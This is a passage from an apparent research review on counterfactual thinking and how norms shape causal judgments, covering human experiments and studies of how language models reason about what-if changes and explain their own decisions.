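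Byrne, Culhane and Tasso tested the mental-model account against a simpler idea, that people undo the last event because it is freshest in memory. In their story, Jones draws a black card, a technical fault stops the game, and the players start again. This time Jones draws red and Brady draws black, so they lose. Brady's draw is still the most recent, but the starting point is now Jones's card from before the fault, which does not fully match either later draw. The order effect disappeared, as the mental-model account predicts but the memory explanation does not.

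The account also predicts that the wording of the rules affects which card people imagine changing. In three experiments by Walsh and Byrne (2004), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, John and then Michael each draw a black card and lose. In the first two experiments, the players needed different colours to win. One group read that the players win "if one or the other but not both" draws a red card. These people should think mainly about red cards, find no match for John's black card and imagine changing it. Another group read a logically equivalent rule, with "black" in place of "red". They should find that John's card matches and imagine changing Michael's instead.

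With the "red" wording, 40% of participants changed only John's card and 24% changed only Michael's. With the "black" wording, the figures were 25% and 38%. In a third experiment, which used another "red" wording and also let the players win with two red cards, they were 33% and 17%. In each of these groups, another 21% to 27% changed both cards. All three differences are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the difference with the "black" wording was marginal and participants read the "red" and "black" versions in separate experiments.

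*Memory Modeling of Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Aka and colleagues, 2024) treats coming up with counterfactuals as a search through memory. In the first experiment, 59 Americans rated 188 fruits and vegetables for how much they would like to eat each one and how likely they were to eat it. A week later, they named the last fruit or vegetable they had eaten and listed ten others they could have eaten instead. Items rated as more desirable were listed more often, as were items rated as more likely to be eaten, with correlations of 0.675 and 0.665 across the 188 items.

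In the model, this is a random walk, in which each item that comes to mind affects what comes next. The chance of moving to an item depends on how desirable and likely it is, how similar it is to what the person actually ate, how common the word for it is, and how closely it resembles the previous item. Someone who has just thought of an orange is therefore more likely to think of a lemon next.

The first experiment cannot separate wishes from expectations, because the desirability and likelihood ratings correlated at 0.959. In every version of the third and fourth experiments, what people listed correlated more strongly with likelihood than with desirability. This would fit the preference for returning to what is normal, although desirability mattered too.

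The two accounts make different predictions. The mental-model account predicts that changing "red" to "black" in a logically equivalent rule can change which player people undo. The memory account predicts that asking for 20 alternatives should bring up different kinds of items from asking for five, as Wang and colleagues found. It also predicts the order of the answers, which the mental-model account does little to predict. But the memory account alone does not explain the coin toss, because a head for Cooper is no more desirable, likely or common than a tail for Jones. Undoing an accident is also a different task from naming another fruit, because the alternative to what happened must prevent the accident.

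### Is the event people undo the one they call the cause?

Kahneman and Miller proposed that people see more causal power in features they can easily imagine being different than in equally important features that are harder to imagine otherwise. They used this to explain why people blame victims of violence. Reports of an attack often present the attacker's behaviour as given, so readers imagine the victim acting differently and come to see the victim as responsible. In an influential 1989 paper on causal ratings, Wells and Gavanski argued that an event seems more causal when people can easily imagine an alternative that would have changed the outcome.

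Kahneman and Tversky's data already suggested that people don't always undo the event they consider the cause. Most people would say that the boy on drugs caused the crash, yet only 31 of 127 first answers removed him. Mandel and Lehman (1996) used a similar accident and asked about causes and counterfactuals separately. People's counterfactuals concentrated on what the driver could have controlled, such as taking another route, but they named the other driver as the cause. The changes they imagined resembled what they thought could have prevented the accident.

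That result shows the answers differ, but imagining alternatives could still influence causal ratings. Mandel tested this in later experiments by directing people's thoughts before they gave ratings. Thinking about what Mr. Jones could have done differently had no reliably larger effect on ratings of him as a cause than thinking about what he had actually done.

People can also expect one person to feel more regret but another to be criticised more. Kahneman and Miller described two men who each give a hitchhiker a lift and get robbed. Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, while Mr. Smith often does. Of 138 people, 88% expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77% expected others to criticise Smith more severely. Jones's unusual action is easier to mentally undo, but Smith's habit of taking risks attracts more criticism.

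In Walsh and Byrne's card games, the wording changed whose draw people mentally undid but hardly changed whom they held responsible. With the "red" wording in the first experiment, people undid John's draw more often, but 70% still expected Michael, who went second, to feel more guilt, and only 10% expected John to. Guilt and blame differ from causal ratings, so this is only indirect evidence about causes.

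Barbara Spellman's *Crediting Causality* (1997) offers a different reason why people favour the later event. It proposes that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Before anyone tosses a coin, Jones and Cooper have a 1/2 chance of winning. The chance is still 1/2 after Jones tosses a head, then drops to 0 when Cooper tosses a tail, so the whole change comes from Cooper's toss. In a causal chain, the first event can make the rest likely and so change the probability most. In four experiments, causal ratings followed this pattern in both kinds of sequence, and Spellman ruled out mutability as the explanation.

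Uneven odds allow a sharper test. Suppose two players each draw one marble from a full sack of 30 red and 70 blue marbles, and win if the colours match. Their chance of winning is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If the first player draws red, the chance falls to 0.30, and if the second then draws blue, it falls to 0. The two draws reduce the chance by 0.28 and 0.30, so they should be judged almost equally responsible for the loss. If the first player draws blue instead, the chance rises to 0.70, and the second player's red draw is responsible for the whole loss.

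Killingberg used sacks with these proportions in another experiment with 327 people, and the odds affected their tendency to undo the later event. Probability therefore seems to matter for undoing as well as for causal ratings. It can't fully explain undoing, because the "red" and "black" rules give the same odds. In some versions of Nordbø's extension of the coin-toss experiment, the order effect disappeared or reversed. Nordbø judges that the results fit a counterfactual account better than Spellman's.

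Blame and credit depend on more than who acts last. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) had players contribute one after another to a team challenge. The last player got less blame or credit if the team's result was already settled before their turn, as Spellman's account predicts.

Henne and colleagues (2021) found a related limit in a study of recency in causal judgment. When the outcome needed both events (a conjunctive structure), people tended to see the later one, which completed what was needed, as more of a cause. When either event was enough (a disjunctive structure), they favoured the earlier one, which had already brought the outcome about. Henne and colleagues argue that a counterfactual model can explain both results, provided it allows for how likely people are to imagine each event going differently. The split that Mandel and Lehman found therefore doesn't rule out a role for counterfactuals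 in causal judgment.

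## What language models do with counterfactuals

The undoing experiments are about choosing what to change, for example so that the merry-go-round horse survives. Most tests of language models measure only whether a model can work out the consequences of a change, such as whether the horse would have held without Billy. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe the usual task as inferring what would have happened under a hypothetical change, which the question supplies.

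### Working out what follows from a change

A model can get such questions right by associating words, without registering that the situation is imaginary. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tried to distinguish these two abilities in five early models. Each model was given a sentence saying that if cats were vegetarians, people would love them. The test then compared the probabilities the model gave to "fish" and "cabbages" as what families would feed cats. On a large set of similar computer-generated items, GPT-3, the strongest of the five, gave the higher probability to the word that fit the imaginary situation, such as "cabbages", 71.3% of the time. It favored that word only 2.5% of the time when the first sentence described the real situation, such as cats being carnivores.

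But the word "vegetarians" could make "cabbages" more likely whatever the rest of the text means. Li and her colleagues therefore added a version whose second sentence began "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer again. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell to 28.0%. For the other four models, it fell by less than nine points or rose. A last experiment replaced the cats with unspecified pets, so that knowing what cats eat wouldn't help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so people feed them fish. GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of these items, compared with 32.2% after "Because the pets are vegetarians". It distinguished "if" from "because", but it still chose the word associated with "vegetarians" in more than half of the "if" items.

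Those models are long out of date. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 11 datasets and looked for the step at which they go wrong. Their worked example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. Let X be tutoring, Z family income, M weekly study hours and Y the exam score:

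M = f_M(X, Z)

Y = f_Y(X, M, Z)

To find out what would have happened with tutoring, we change X, keep Z as it was, calculate the new M, and use it to calculate the new Y. Study time (M) rises to nine hours and the score (Y) rises to 85.

Yang and colleagues split counterfactual reasoning into four tasks. The model had to identify the variables, draw the causal links between them, spot which variable the question changes, and work out the new values of M and Y. For each task they supplied the correct results of the earlier ones, so that one mistake would not cause the next. The models were good at drawing the links and spotting the change. They had more trouble identifying M, which a text often leaves unstated, and working out the new values. On a set of short what-if questions called CRASS, GPT-5 scored 92 out of 100 for the new M and 88 for the new Y, while Llama 4 Scout scored 70 and 64.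 Every model did worse on Y than on M in all 11 datasets, even when given the correct causal links.

Some of the lost points are debatable. One text describes a runner who collapses during a marathon, and the expected intermediate cause is dehydration. Yang and colleagues mark "overexertion" wrong, though many people would accept it. The datasets also include pictures and computer code, on which the models did worse than on text. The text results are therefore the better guide to how a model would handle a written vignette.

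Language models still have difficulty with longer chains of consequences. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Many of the questions came from forums about alternative history and invented worlds. Because such questions have no single right answer, GPT-5.4 judged the responses. It broke each response into causal links, checked whether the text supported each link, and marked the whole response against a list of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, with 51.99. In the weaker responses, every model's most common fault was a causal gap, such as a consequence with no explanation of how the change would lead to it. GPT-5.5 departed from the premise in 14.5% of its weaker responses, compared with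 30% to 39% for the other models.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.833 with those of human raters. But the study compares the models with a perfect score, not with people, who might also leave gaps when explaining a world without smartphones.

### Guessing the alternative behind a "why" question

A "why" question usually contrasts what happened with something that didn't, which researchers call the foil. The speaker rarely mentions the foil, so the listener has to come up with it. The bank robber Willie Sutton said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking wanted to know why he robbed at all. Coming up with the foil is much closer to undoing than the tests above are.

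Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people and models do it. They wrote five scenarios in three versions each, which gave 15 vignettes of three sentences. In one vignette, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than opening the window, and it is hotter outside than inside. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The person asking could mean:

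- why Sally and not Frank opened it
- why she opened it instead of leaving it shut
- why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning

In another version it is hotter inside and opening the window works better, which could change what the question seems to mean.

For each vignette, 51 Americans chose which of three alternatives the questioner meant. Three other groups, of 48 to 52 people, chose among the same alternatives, but each answered a different question. One group said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did (prior expectation). Another learned what she did and said which alternative was closest to it (closeness). The last group also learned what she did, and said what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

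Besch and Gerstenberg then checked which group's answers best predicted the chosen foils. Across the 45 alternatives, the share of people who chose each one as the foil correlated at 0.82 with hindsight expectation, 0.62 with closeness and 0.58 with prior expectation. The three predictors overlap a lot, but hindsight expectation was still the strongest in a regression that included all three. The window vignette suggests why. Before anyone acts, Frank seems most likely to do something, because only he is hot. Once we know that Sally opened the window, we can guess that she was hot too or was doing him a favour, and we wonder instead why she didn't use the air conditioning. This fits norm theory's claim that an event brings its own alternatives to mind after it happens.

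Four language models then answered all four questions about every vignette, 50 times each. They had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. The table shows how much of the variation in foil choices each predictor explained. The predictors for each model were its own answers to the other questions.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
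|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | 33% | 12% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| Closeness | 37% | 6% | 4% | 21% | 8% |
| Hindsight expectation | 67% | 37% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Vignettes where the model's most common foil was also people's | – | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Random guessing would match people's most common foil in about five vignettes. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than this, and Mistral-7B did hardly better. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B usually agreed with people. Hindsight expectation best predicted their choices, as it did people's, but less strongly. The effect of closeness was reversed for Mistral-7B, which tended to choose foils it had not picked as close to what happened.

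The two larger models still missed how people's choices were spread. Besch and Gerstenberg measured this with cross-entropy, which is high when a model rarely gives an answer that many people gave. If p_i is the share of people who chose option i and q_i is the share of the model's answers:

H = −Σ p_i ln q_i

Lower scores are better, and a model that chooses each of the three options a third of the time always scores ln 3, or about 1.10. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.2 did worse, scoring 1.65 and 1.75. Comparing one half of the human sample with the other gave 0.86. If people split 70 to 30 between two options and a model chooses the first all 50 times, it scores about 1.40 after the study's small correction for options the model never chose.

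Besch and Gerstenberg also tested the predictors with a second statistical model of individual choices. For people, hindsight expectation predicted choices clearly better than a baseline that treats all three foils as equally likely. For the language models, no predictor did better than the baseline. They conclude that a model's choice of foil is not reliably tied to its own judgment of what could have happened. But this test heavily penalises answers that are nearly always the same, so it may understate the connection in GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B. The study also used only five scenarios, and a model that could reason before answering might do better.

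The task also differs from undoing in that nothing bad has to happen in the story, participants choose from a list, and the foil replaces the event itself rather than something that led up to it. Participants are also guessing what someone else had in mind. If a model agreed with people on this task, that would therefore not show that it tends to undo the same events as they do.

### Counterfactuals about a model's own decisions

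Researchers also ask models to explain a decision by changing the input until the decision would be different. For example, a doctor might want to know what would have to change about a patient for the model to predict a low risk of heart disease. In this task the model chooses the change, but the change must alter the model's own answer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on datasets small enough to check every possibility. One combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. A model first predicted for each of them whether they earned more than $50,000, which showed exactly where its prediction switched. The researchers then asked it to change a person's details so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and gave it the new details in a fresh conversation to see whether it did.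 If z is the original person, z′ the model's altered version and z* the nearest person with the opposite prediction, then

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full width of the dataset.

With no further instructions, the models' changes to the income cases switched the prediction 97% of the time on average, but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always switched the prediction, but its changes exceeded the smallest change needed by an average distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible value for every feature 46% of the time.

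When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change that would switch their prediction, most of the changes were too small. In the income cases, only 36% switched the prediction. Across all the datasets, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time. The reasoning models could pick the nearest of four options in 98% to 100% of trials, so trouble with measuring distance does not explain their failures. The researchers also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. It wrote as though some other system would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

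Language models fail in a similar way on mathematics problems. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise a problem about the weight of a parcel so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when it solved the problem in a new conversation. Most of the seven models they tested reached the target answer less than 10% of the time on this set of problems.

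Larger models seem to do better on some tasks. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and larger models more often changed the words that people had marked as evidence. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but replacing "terrible" with "great" in a review is easier than finding the exact income boundary, and Kalyvas and colleagues could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. When a model in their study had to name its reasons first, its edits matched the human evidence more closely but changed its answer less often, so an explanation can look more human while being a worse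 guide to what the model would do.

Training can improve this kind of self-prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models and edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when its two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained two other models on thousands of such results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at this, and also at predicting whether their answer would change without a hint in the prompt, which the training had not covered. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) uses similar training and checks whether a model's predictions fit its current behaviour better than its behaviour before training.

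However, when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the behaviour of one of them, the other model predicted that behaviour just as well. They found no evidence that a model has special access to its own workings.

This is only weak evidence about undoing, because a model needs to know how it makes decisions to change its own prediction, but only needs to know about traffic to undo Mr. Jones's accident. People also don't make the smallest possible change. None of Kahneman and Tversky's students imagined Jones arriving a few seconds earlier, and Dehghanighobadi and colleagues cite studies in which people correcting misclassified images made larger and more meaningful changes than algorithms did. A model that always found the smallest change could therefore be less like people than one that didn't.

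### A test of undoing for models

Searches of preprint archives and the web turned up no study that gives language models the classic undoing stories and compares their answers with people's, though one may exist. Such a study would be fairly easy to run, because researchers could reuse most of the design of the human experiments.

Each story first needs matched versions. Suppose Nadia is driving a wedding cake to a hotel when a van hits her car. In one version she leaves at her usual time but takes an unfamiliar road, and in the other she takes her usual road but leaves early. Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists abnormality, intention, timing and controllability as the main influences on which events people mentally undo, and each needs its own pair of versions. A pair that tests controllability could have Nadia lose ten minutes by stopping for coffee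 in one version and because a bridge is closed in the other. The van driver should do nothing wrong in at least some stories. The driver in Kahneman and Tversky's story was on drugs, and a model that tends to condemn rule-breaking might pick him for that reason alone.

People and models should then complete the sentence "If only..." in their own words, because a list of options would supply the alternatives that the test is meant to elicit. Both should get the same instructions and a limit of one sentence, since chatbots often offer several ideas at once. Researchers should start a new conversation for each model completion and collect many completions per version to see how the model's answers vary.

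Next, researchers have to sort the completions into categories fixed in advance. For the Nadia story, they could use Kahneman and Tversky's categories: the route, the time, the driver's own reaction, the other vehicle and anything else. Two people should sort the completions independently, without knowing which version the writer read or whether the writer was a person or a model. They could also note whether each proposed change would have prevented the crash, and whether it removes something unusual or adds something unlikely.

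A comparison between models and people should use the factor effect, not just the most popular answer. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, the effect is 38 percentage points for an unusual route and 23 for an unusual departure time. A model that always changed whatever was unusual would have an effect of 100 points. Because the study had so few participants, the human figure of 38 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a new study would need a larger human sample to tell whether a model matches the human effect or moderately exaggerates it.

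Finally, the test needs new stories alongside the famous ones, which models have probably read. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that when the usual conditions of a task were changed, GPT-4 did better if the new conditions were familiar. For example, it was better at arithmetic in base 8 or 16, which are common in computing, than in base 9 or 11. If a new group of people showed the human pattern for both Jones and Nadia, but a model showed it only for Jones, memory would be the most likely explanation.

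## How norms change what people call the cause

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that when people explain a fire, they name an abnormal condition, such as a dropped match, as the cause and treat whatever is always present, such as oxygen, as background. Which condition counts as abnormal depends on the setting. If a factory keeps oxygen away from a process that throws off sparks, people would blame a fire there on the oxygen that leaked in, not on the sparks.

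Many philosophers thought that singling out one necessary condition as "the cause" had little to do with causation itself. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) quotes David Lewis, who had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Experiments have since found that people follow regular patterns when they choose which condition to call the cause.

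### The pen story

The best-known of these experiments comes from Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, and the receptionist has repeatedly emailed the faculty to remind them of the rule. On Monday morning, an assistant meets Professor Smith by the desk, and both take pens. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but she has no pens left.

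Knobe and Fraser asked participants about the professor and the assistant separately. Knobe reports in *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010) that most said the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, although both had done the same thing with the same result. In the story, faculty members typically take pens, so the professor broke a rule but did nothing unusual for a professor.

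On its own, this is weak evidence, because the experiment had only 18 participants and compared two people within one story who differ in status as well as in what the rules allow. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) controlled for status by adding a version in which both groups may take pens. Participants were then less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. The story also has a weakness that Sytsma, Livengood and Rose point out in *Two types of typicality* (2012): several hours pass before the receptionist needs a pen, so a reader could suppose that other people took pens in the meantime.

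### How one person's wrongdoing affects another's rating

In an 1870 American court case, Carter v. Towne, the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it, but in a place where they knew the child could reach it. The child found the gunpowder and was injured. The court decided that the defendant did not cause the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

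Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary judgments in *Causal superseding* (2015). In their first experiment, 60 people read about Sue and Bill, who end up with a matching pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from an antique store. Bill buys the right one from a friend or steals it from him, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person "caused them to possess the paired set of bookends".

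In a conjunctive structure, where the outcome requires both events, people rate an event as more of a cause when it breaks a norm. This is called the abnormality effect. Bill's average rating was 4.80 when he bought his bookend and 5.97 when he stole it. Sue's rating fell from 4.40 to 3.37 when Bill stole his, although she did the same thing in both versions. Kominsky and colleagues call this drop causal superseding.

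The second experiment gave 120 people stories in which two co-workers, Billy and Suzy, use a central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes some emails. When the company had forbidden Billy to use the computer at that hour, his rating as a cause rose from 3.97 to 5.98 and Suzy's fell from 4.12 to 2.13. In half of the stories the lost emails held important customer information, and in the other half they held dangerous viruses, so losing them was good. Suzy's rating fell even when the outcome was good, from 4.27 to 2.90, though this drop of 1.37 points was smaller than the 1.99 for both outcomes together. The difference between good and bad outcomes was not statistically reliable, but it was close enough that a larger experiment might find a reliable difference.

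In both experiments, one person's rating fell by about as much as the other's rose, as though participants were dividing a fixed amount of causation between the two. People don't generally judge this way. Kominsky and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan in which people held each of several causes fully responsible when the outcome needed all of them.

McGill and Tenbrunsel (2000) had earlier found a related pattern for mutability. In their study, two factors together produced an outcome, and the rating people gave the first depended on how easily they could imagine the second being different. If they could easily do so, they rated the first factor lower when the second was very likely to bring about the outcome, and higher when it was unlikely to.

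### When either event is enough

Kominsky and colleagues then varied the causal structure in their third experiment. Billy and Suzy arrive at their office at nine, and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is supposed to be there at nine, and Billy is either allowed to come then or forbidden to. The detector responds either to two people entering together (a conjunctive structure) or to any one person (a disjunctive structure). The researchers asked only about Suzy.

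The fourth experiment varied probability instead of a rule. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice. In one version he needs to roll more than 2, which has a probability of 35/36. In the other he needs more than 11, which has a probability of 1/36. To win the conjunctive game he needs both heads and a high enough roll, while in the disjunctive game either is enough. Alex gets heads and rolls high enough. Participants rated how much they agreed that he won because of the coin flip.

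The table shows the average ratings of the person or event that stayed the same in each experiment.

| What people rated | Structure | Other event normal | Other event abnormal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue buying a bookend | Conjunctive | 4.40 | 3.37 | −1.03 |
| Suzy using the computer | Conjunctive | 4.12 | 2.13 | −1.99 |
| Suzy setting off the detector | Conjunctive | 4.11 | 2.46 | −1.65 |
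| Suzy setting off the detector | Disjunctive | 4.62 | 4.53 | −0.09 |
| Alex's coin flip | Conjunctive | 5.19 | 2.88 | −2.31 |
| Alex's coin flip | Disjunctive | 4.27 | 4.46 | +0.19 |

Superseding occurred in every conjunctive case and in neither disjunctive one. It was largest in the coin-and-dice game, where nobody did anything wrong.

These last two experiments don't show how people rate the abnormal event in a disjunctive structure. Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (2025), had people choose between the two events. In their first experiment, 51 adults watched cartoon stars being switched on. One star spun all four times, and another, which had cracks in it, spun two times out of four. The stars sat on a music box. A big box played only if both stars spun, and a small box played if at least one did. In the final trial, both stars spun, the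 box played, and participants said which star's spinning better explained the music.

People tended to choose the unreliable star, whose success was more surprising, when they saw the big box, and the reliable star when they saw the small one. Other participants saw a trial in which neither star spun and the box stayed silent. This swaps the structures. The big box becomes disjunctive, because one failure is enough to silence it, and the small box becomes conjunctive, because it falls silent only if both stars fail. The abnormal event in that trial was the failure of the star that sometimes worked, and the normal event was the failure of a star that had never worked. Over both kinds of trial, adults chose the abnormal event 78% of the time in conjunctive structures and the normal event 79% of the time in disjunctive ones. Whether the music played made no reliable difference.

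A second experiment used stars that worked three times out of four and one time out of four, and the results were 67% and 86%. The 67% was not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing, but the difference between the structures was clear again.

A choice between two events can't show whether the normal event came to seem more of a cause or the abnormal one less. In the disjunctive rows of the table, the rating of the unchanged event hardly moved, which suggests the latter. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) asked for ratings and found that when either person's action was enough to produce the outcome, people rated a rule-breaker as less of a cause than someone who did the same thing with permission.

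The two preferences are opposite, so they can cancel out in a study that pools both structures. In Ozdemir and Walker's first experiment, participants chose the abnormal event about 50% of the time on average.

### Colliding balls and outcomes still to come

In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) used animations of colliding objects instead of written stories. They found the same patterns, even though the animations showed no people to praise or blame.

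Ozdemir and Walker used a similar display in their third experiment. Two fans can each blow a grey ball into a red one, which may then roll into a goal. Both grey balls are needed to push the red ball in if it starts far from the goal (the conjunctive case), but one is enough if it starts close (the disjunctive case). Among 73 adults, 71% chose the abnormal fan in conjunctive cases and 79% chose the normal one in disjunctive cases. These figures are close to those for the music boxes, although here people could see how each cause worked.

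Henne and colleagues tested whether norms affect causal judgments made before the outcome happens. In each of their videos, two balls collide, one heads through a forked tube towards a goal, and a paddle either moves or stays still. The video stops before the ball arrives. Before watching, participants read either that the balls should not collide or that the paddle should behave differently from how it does in the video. Afterwards, they completed the sentence "________ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle, the tube or some other event.

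The 275 participants in the first experiment favoured whichever event broke the norm. Breaking the norm multiplied an event's odds of being chosen by about 14 in one video, 9 in another and 3 in the third, where the paddle moved after the collision. If half the participants would otherwise have chosen an event, breaking the norm would raise that share to 93% in the first video and 73% in the third. Henne and colleagues suspected that people were also favouring the most recent event, so they showed 365 other people the two events in both orders. Recency and norm-breaking each made people more likely to choose an event.

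The last experiment did not state a rule. Half of the 211 participants watched five videos in which the balls never collided, and the other half watched five in which the paddle always moved to block the tube. Everyone then saw a video in which the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. People again tended to choose the event that differed from the earlier videos as the cause. Some participants saw plain balls, while others saw balls with faces and read that people were controlling them. Those who saw faces were more likely to say that the collision was intentional, but their choice of cause did not reliably differ.

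### Unusual behaviour and broken rules

In these experiments, unlikely events and forbidden ones had much the same effect. Results for people's behaviour are harder to reconcile. Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the pen story so that assistants never take pens and professors always do. The professor's behaviour is then statistically normal, but participants still tended to see him as the cause, which suggests that the prescriptive norm has its own influence. Knobe also cites Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in which participants read about a woman's decision to seek an abortion. Those who opposed abortion, and so thought her action wrong, were more inclined than those who supported abortion rights to see the same decision as a cause of what happened later.

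Roxborough and Cumby also concluded that statistical norms matter, because their participants rated the professor differently from Knobe and Fraser's. But they had not planned this comparison, which was between students in one country and 18 students in another. Sytsma and colleagues therefore ran new experiments that separated two meanings of "unusual". If 90% of a university's philosophy professors almost never smoke during seminar breaks and one always does, her smoking is unusual for the group but typical of her.

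In one experiment, 151 people read versions of the pen story that varied whether professors and assistants generally take pens, and their causal ratings did not reliably change. The rule in the story might have outweighed the information about habits, so Sytsma and colleagues removed the rule and asked another 183 people. The average rating was almost identical for characters who did what their group usually does and characters who didn't.

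A character's own habits did affect the ratings, but in the opposite direction from the abnormality effect. People rated a character as more of a cause when he habitually took pens than when he almost never did. The effect of habit could even outweigh the effect of the rule. People rated John, an assistant who was allowed to take pens and usually did, as more of a cause than Professor Smith, who broke the rule but rarely took pens.

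Sytsma and colleagues then rewrote the story to remove the delay before the pens run out, and the effect of individual habit remained. In their largest experiment, 760 people each read one of 16 versions that varied both kinds of habit for both characters. Again, only individual habit affected the ratings. This resembles the result from the hitchhiker stories described earlier, in which people expected others to criticise a driver more severely if he often took the risk of giving strangers a lift.

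These findings conflict with a simple rule that people favour whatever is statistically unusual. The difference may be that readers can infer something about a person's character from a record of taking other people's pens, whereas a low chance of rolling a double six means only that the roll was unlikely. The experiments also differ in their outcomes, since Alex's game ends well and running out of pens is a problem. However, the experiment with colliding balls shows that statistical norms can matter without a bad outcome. A better test would vary habits and chances within the same story.

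### How far the effects hold up

The abnormality effect in conjunctive structures has good support. It appears in scenarios about stolen bookends, forbidden computer use and malfunctioning paddles, and Henne and colleagues found it in four experiments with 1,210 people. Their statistics for the first three experiments probably make the results look more certain than they are. They abandoned their preregistered analysis because it could not handle more than two answers, and the replacement treats several answers from one person as though they came from different people. The fourth experiment avoids this problem because each participant made only one causal choice, and the effect was still clear.

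There is much less evidence from other languages and cultures. Sytsma and colleagues tested only native English speakers, and Henne and colleagues and Ozdemir and Walker recruited in the United States. Knobe reports wider evidence for a related effect on judgments of intention. In one experiment, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the programme harms it, but that he helped it unintentionally if the programme helps. The same pattern appeared among Hindi speakers and, in a simplified version of the experiment, among four-year-olds. These results make it more plausible that moral judgments affect causal ratings in other cultures too, but people could treat intention and causation differently.

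Ozdemir and Walker found only one earlier study of how norms affect children's choice of a cause. Samland and colleagues (2016) had adapted the pen story for five-year-olds. In their version, bears may take pens and hedgehogs may not. A bear and a hedgehog take five each, and none are left. Children and adults both tended to say that the hedgehog caused the problem. When the hedgehog didn't know the rule, adults no longer singled it out, but children still did. The children may simply have matched a "problem" with the animal that did something wrong, so the study can't show whether unusual events have the same effect on them.

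Ozdemir and Walker gave children aged five to seven the same stars, music boxes and fans as the adults, with 32 children in each experiment. With the stars, 31 children in the first experiment and 30 in the second chose the normal event rather than the abnormal one, whatever the causal structure. The children may have matched working stars with music and broken stars with silence.

With the fans, the children's pattern of answers was closer to the adults'. They chose the abnormal fan in 43% of conjunctive cases and only 6% of disjunctive ones, so the causal structure affected their choices. But even in conjunctive cases they did not prefer the abnormal fan as adults do, and the size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few children. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that seeing how the balls move one another helped the children imagine what would have happened otherwise. Across the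 three experiments, more than half of the children first answered "both" and chose one cause only when the experimenter pressed them.

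## Why norms change causal judgments

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why breaking a norm changes how much an event seems to be a cause. People may imagine some alternatives more readily than others, they may want to blame someone, they may take "caused" to mean "was accountable for", or they may name whichever cause is most worth mentioning. All four can explain why people name Billy, who climbed onto the merry-go-round horse against the rules, as the cause of its breaking. They make different predictions for stories where one child alone would have broken the horse, where there is nobody to blame, or where the rule-breaker didn't know the rule.

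### Imagining what normally happens

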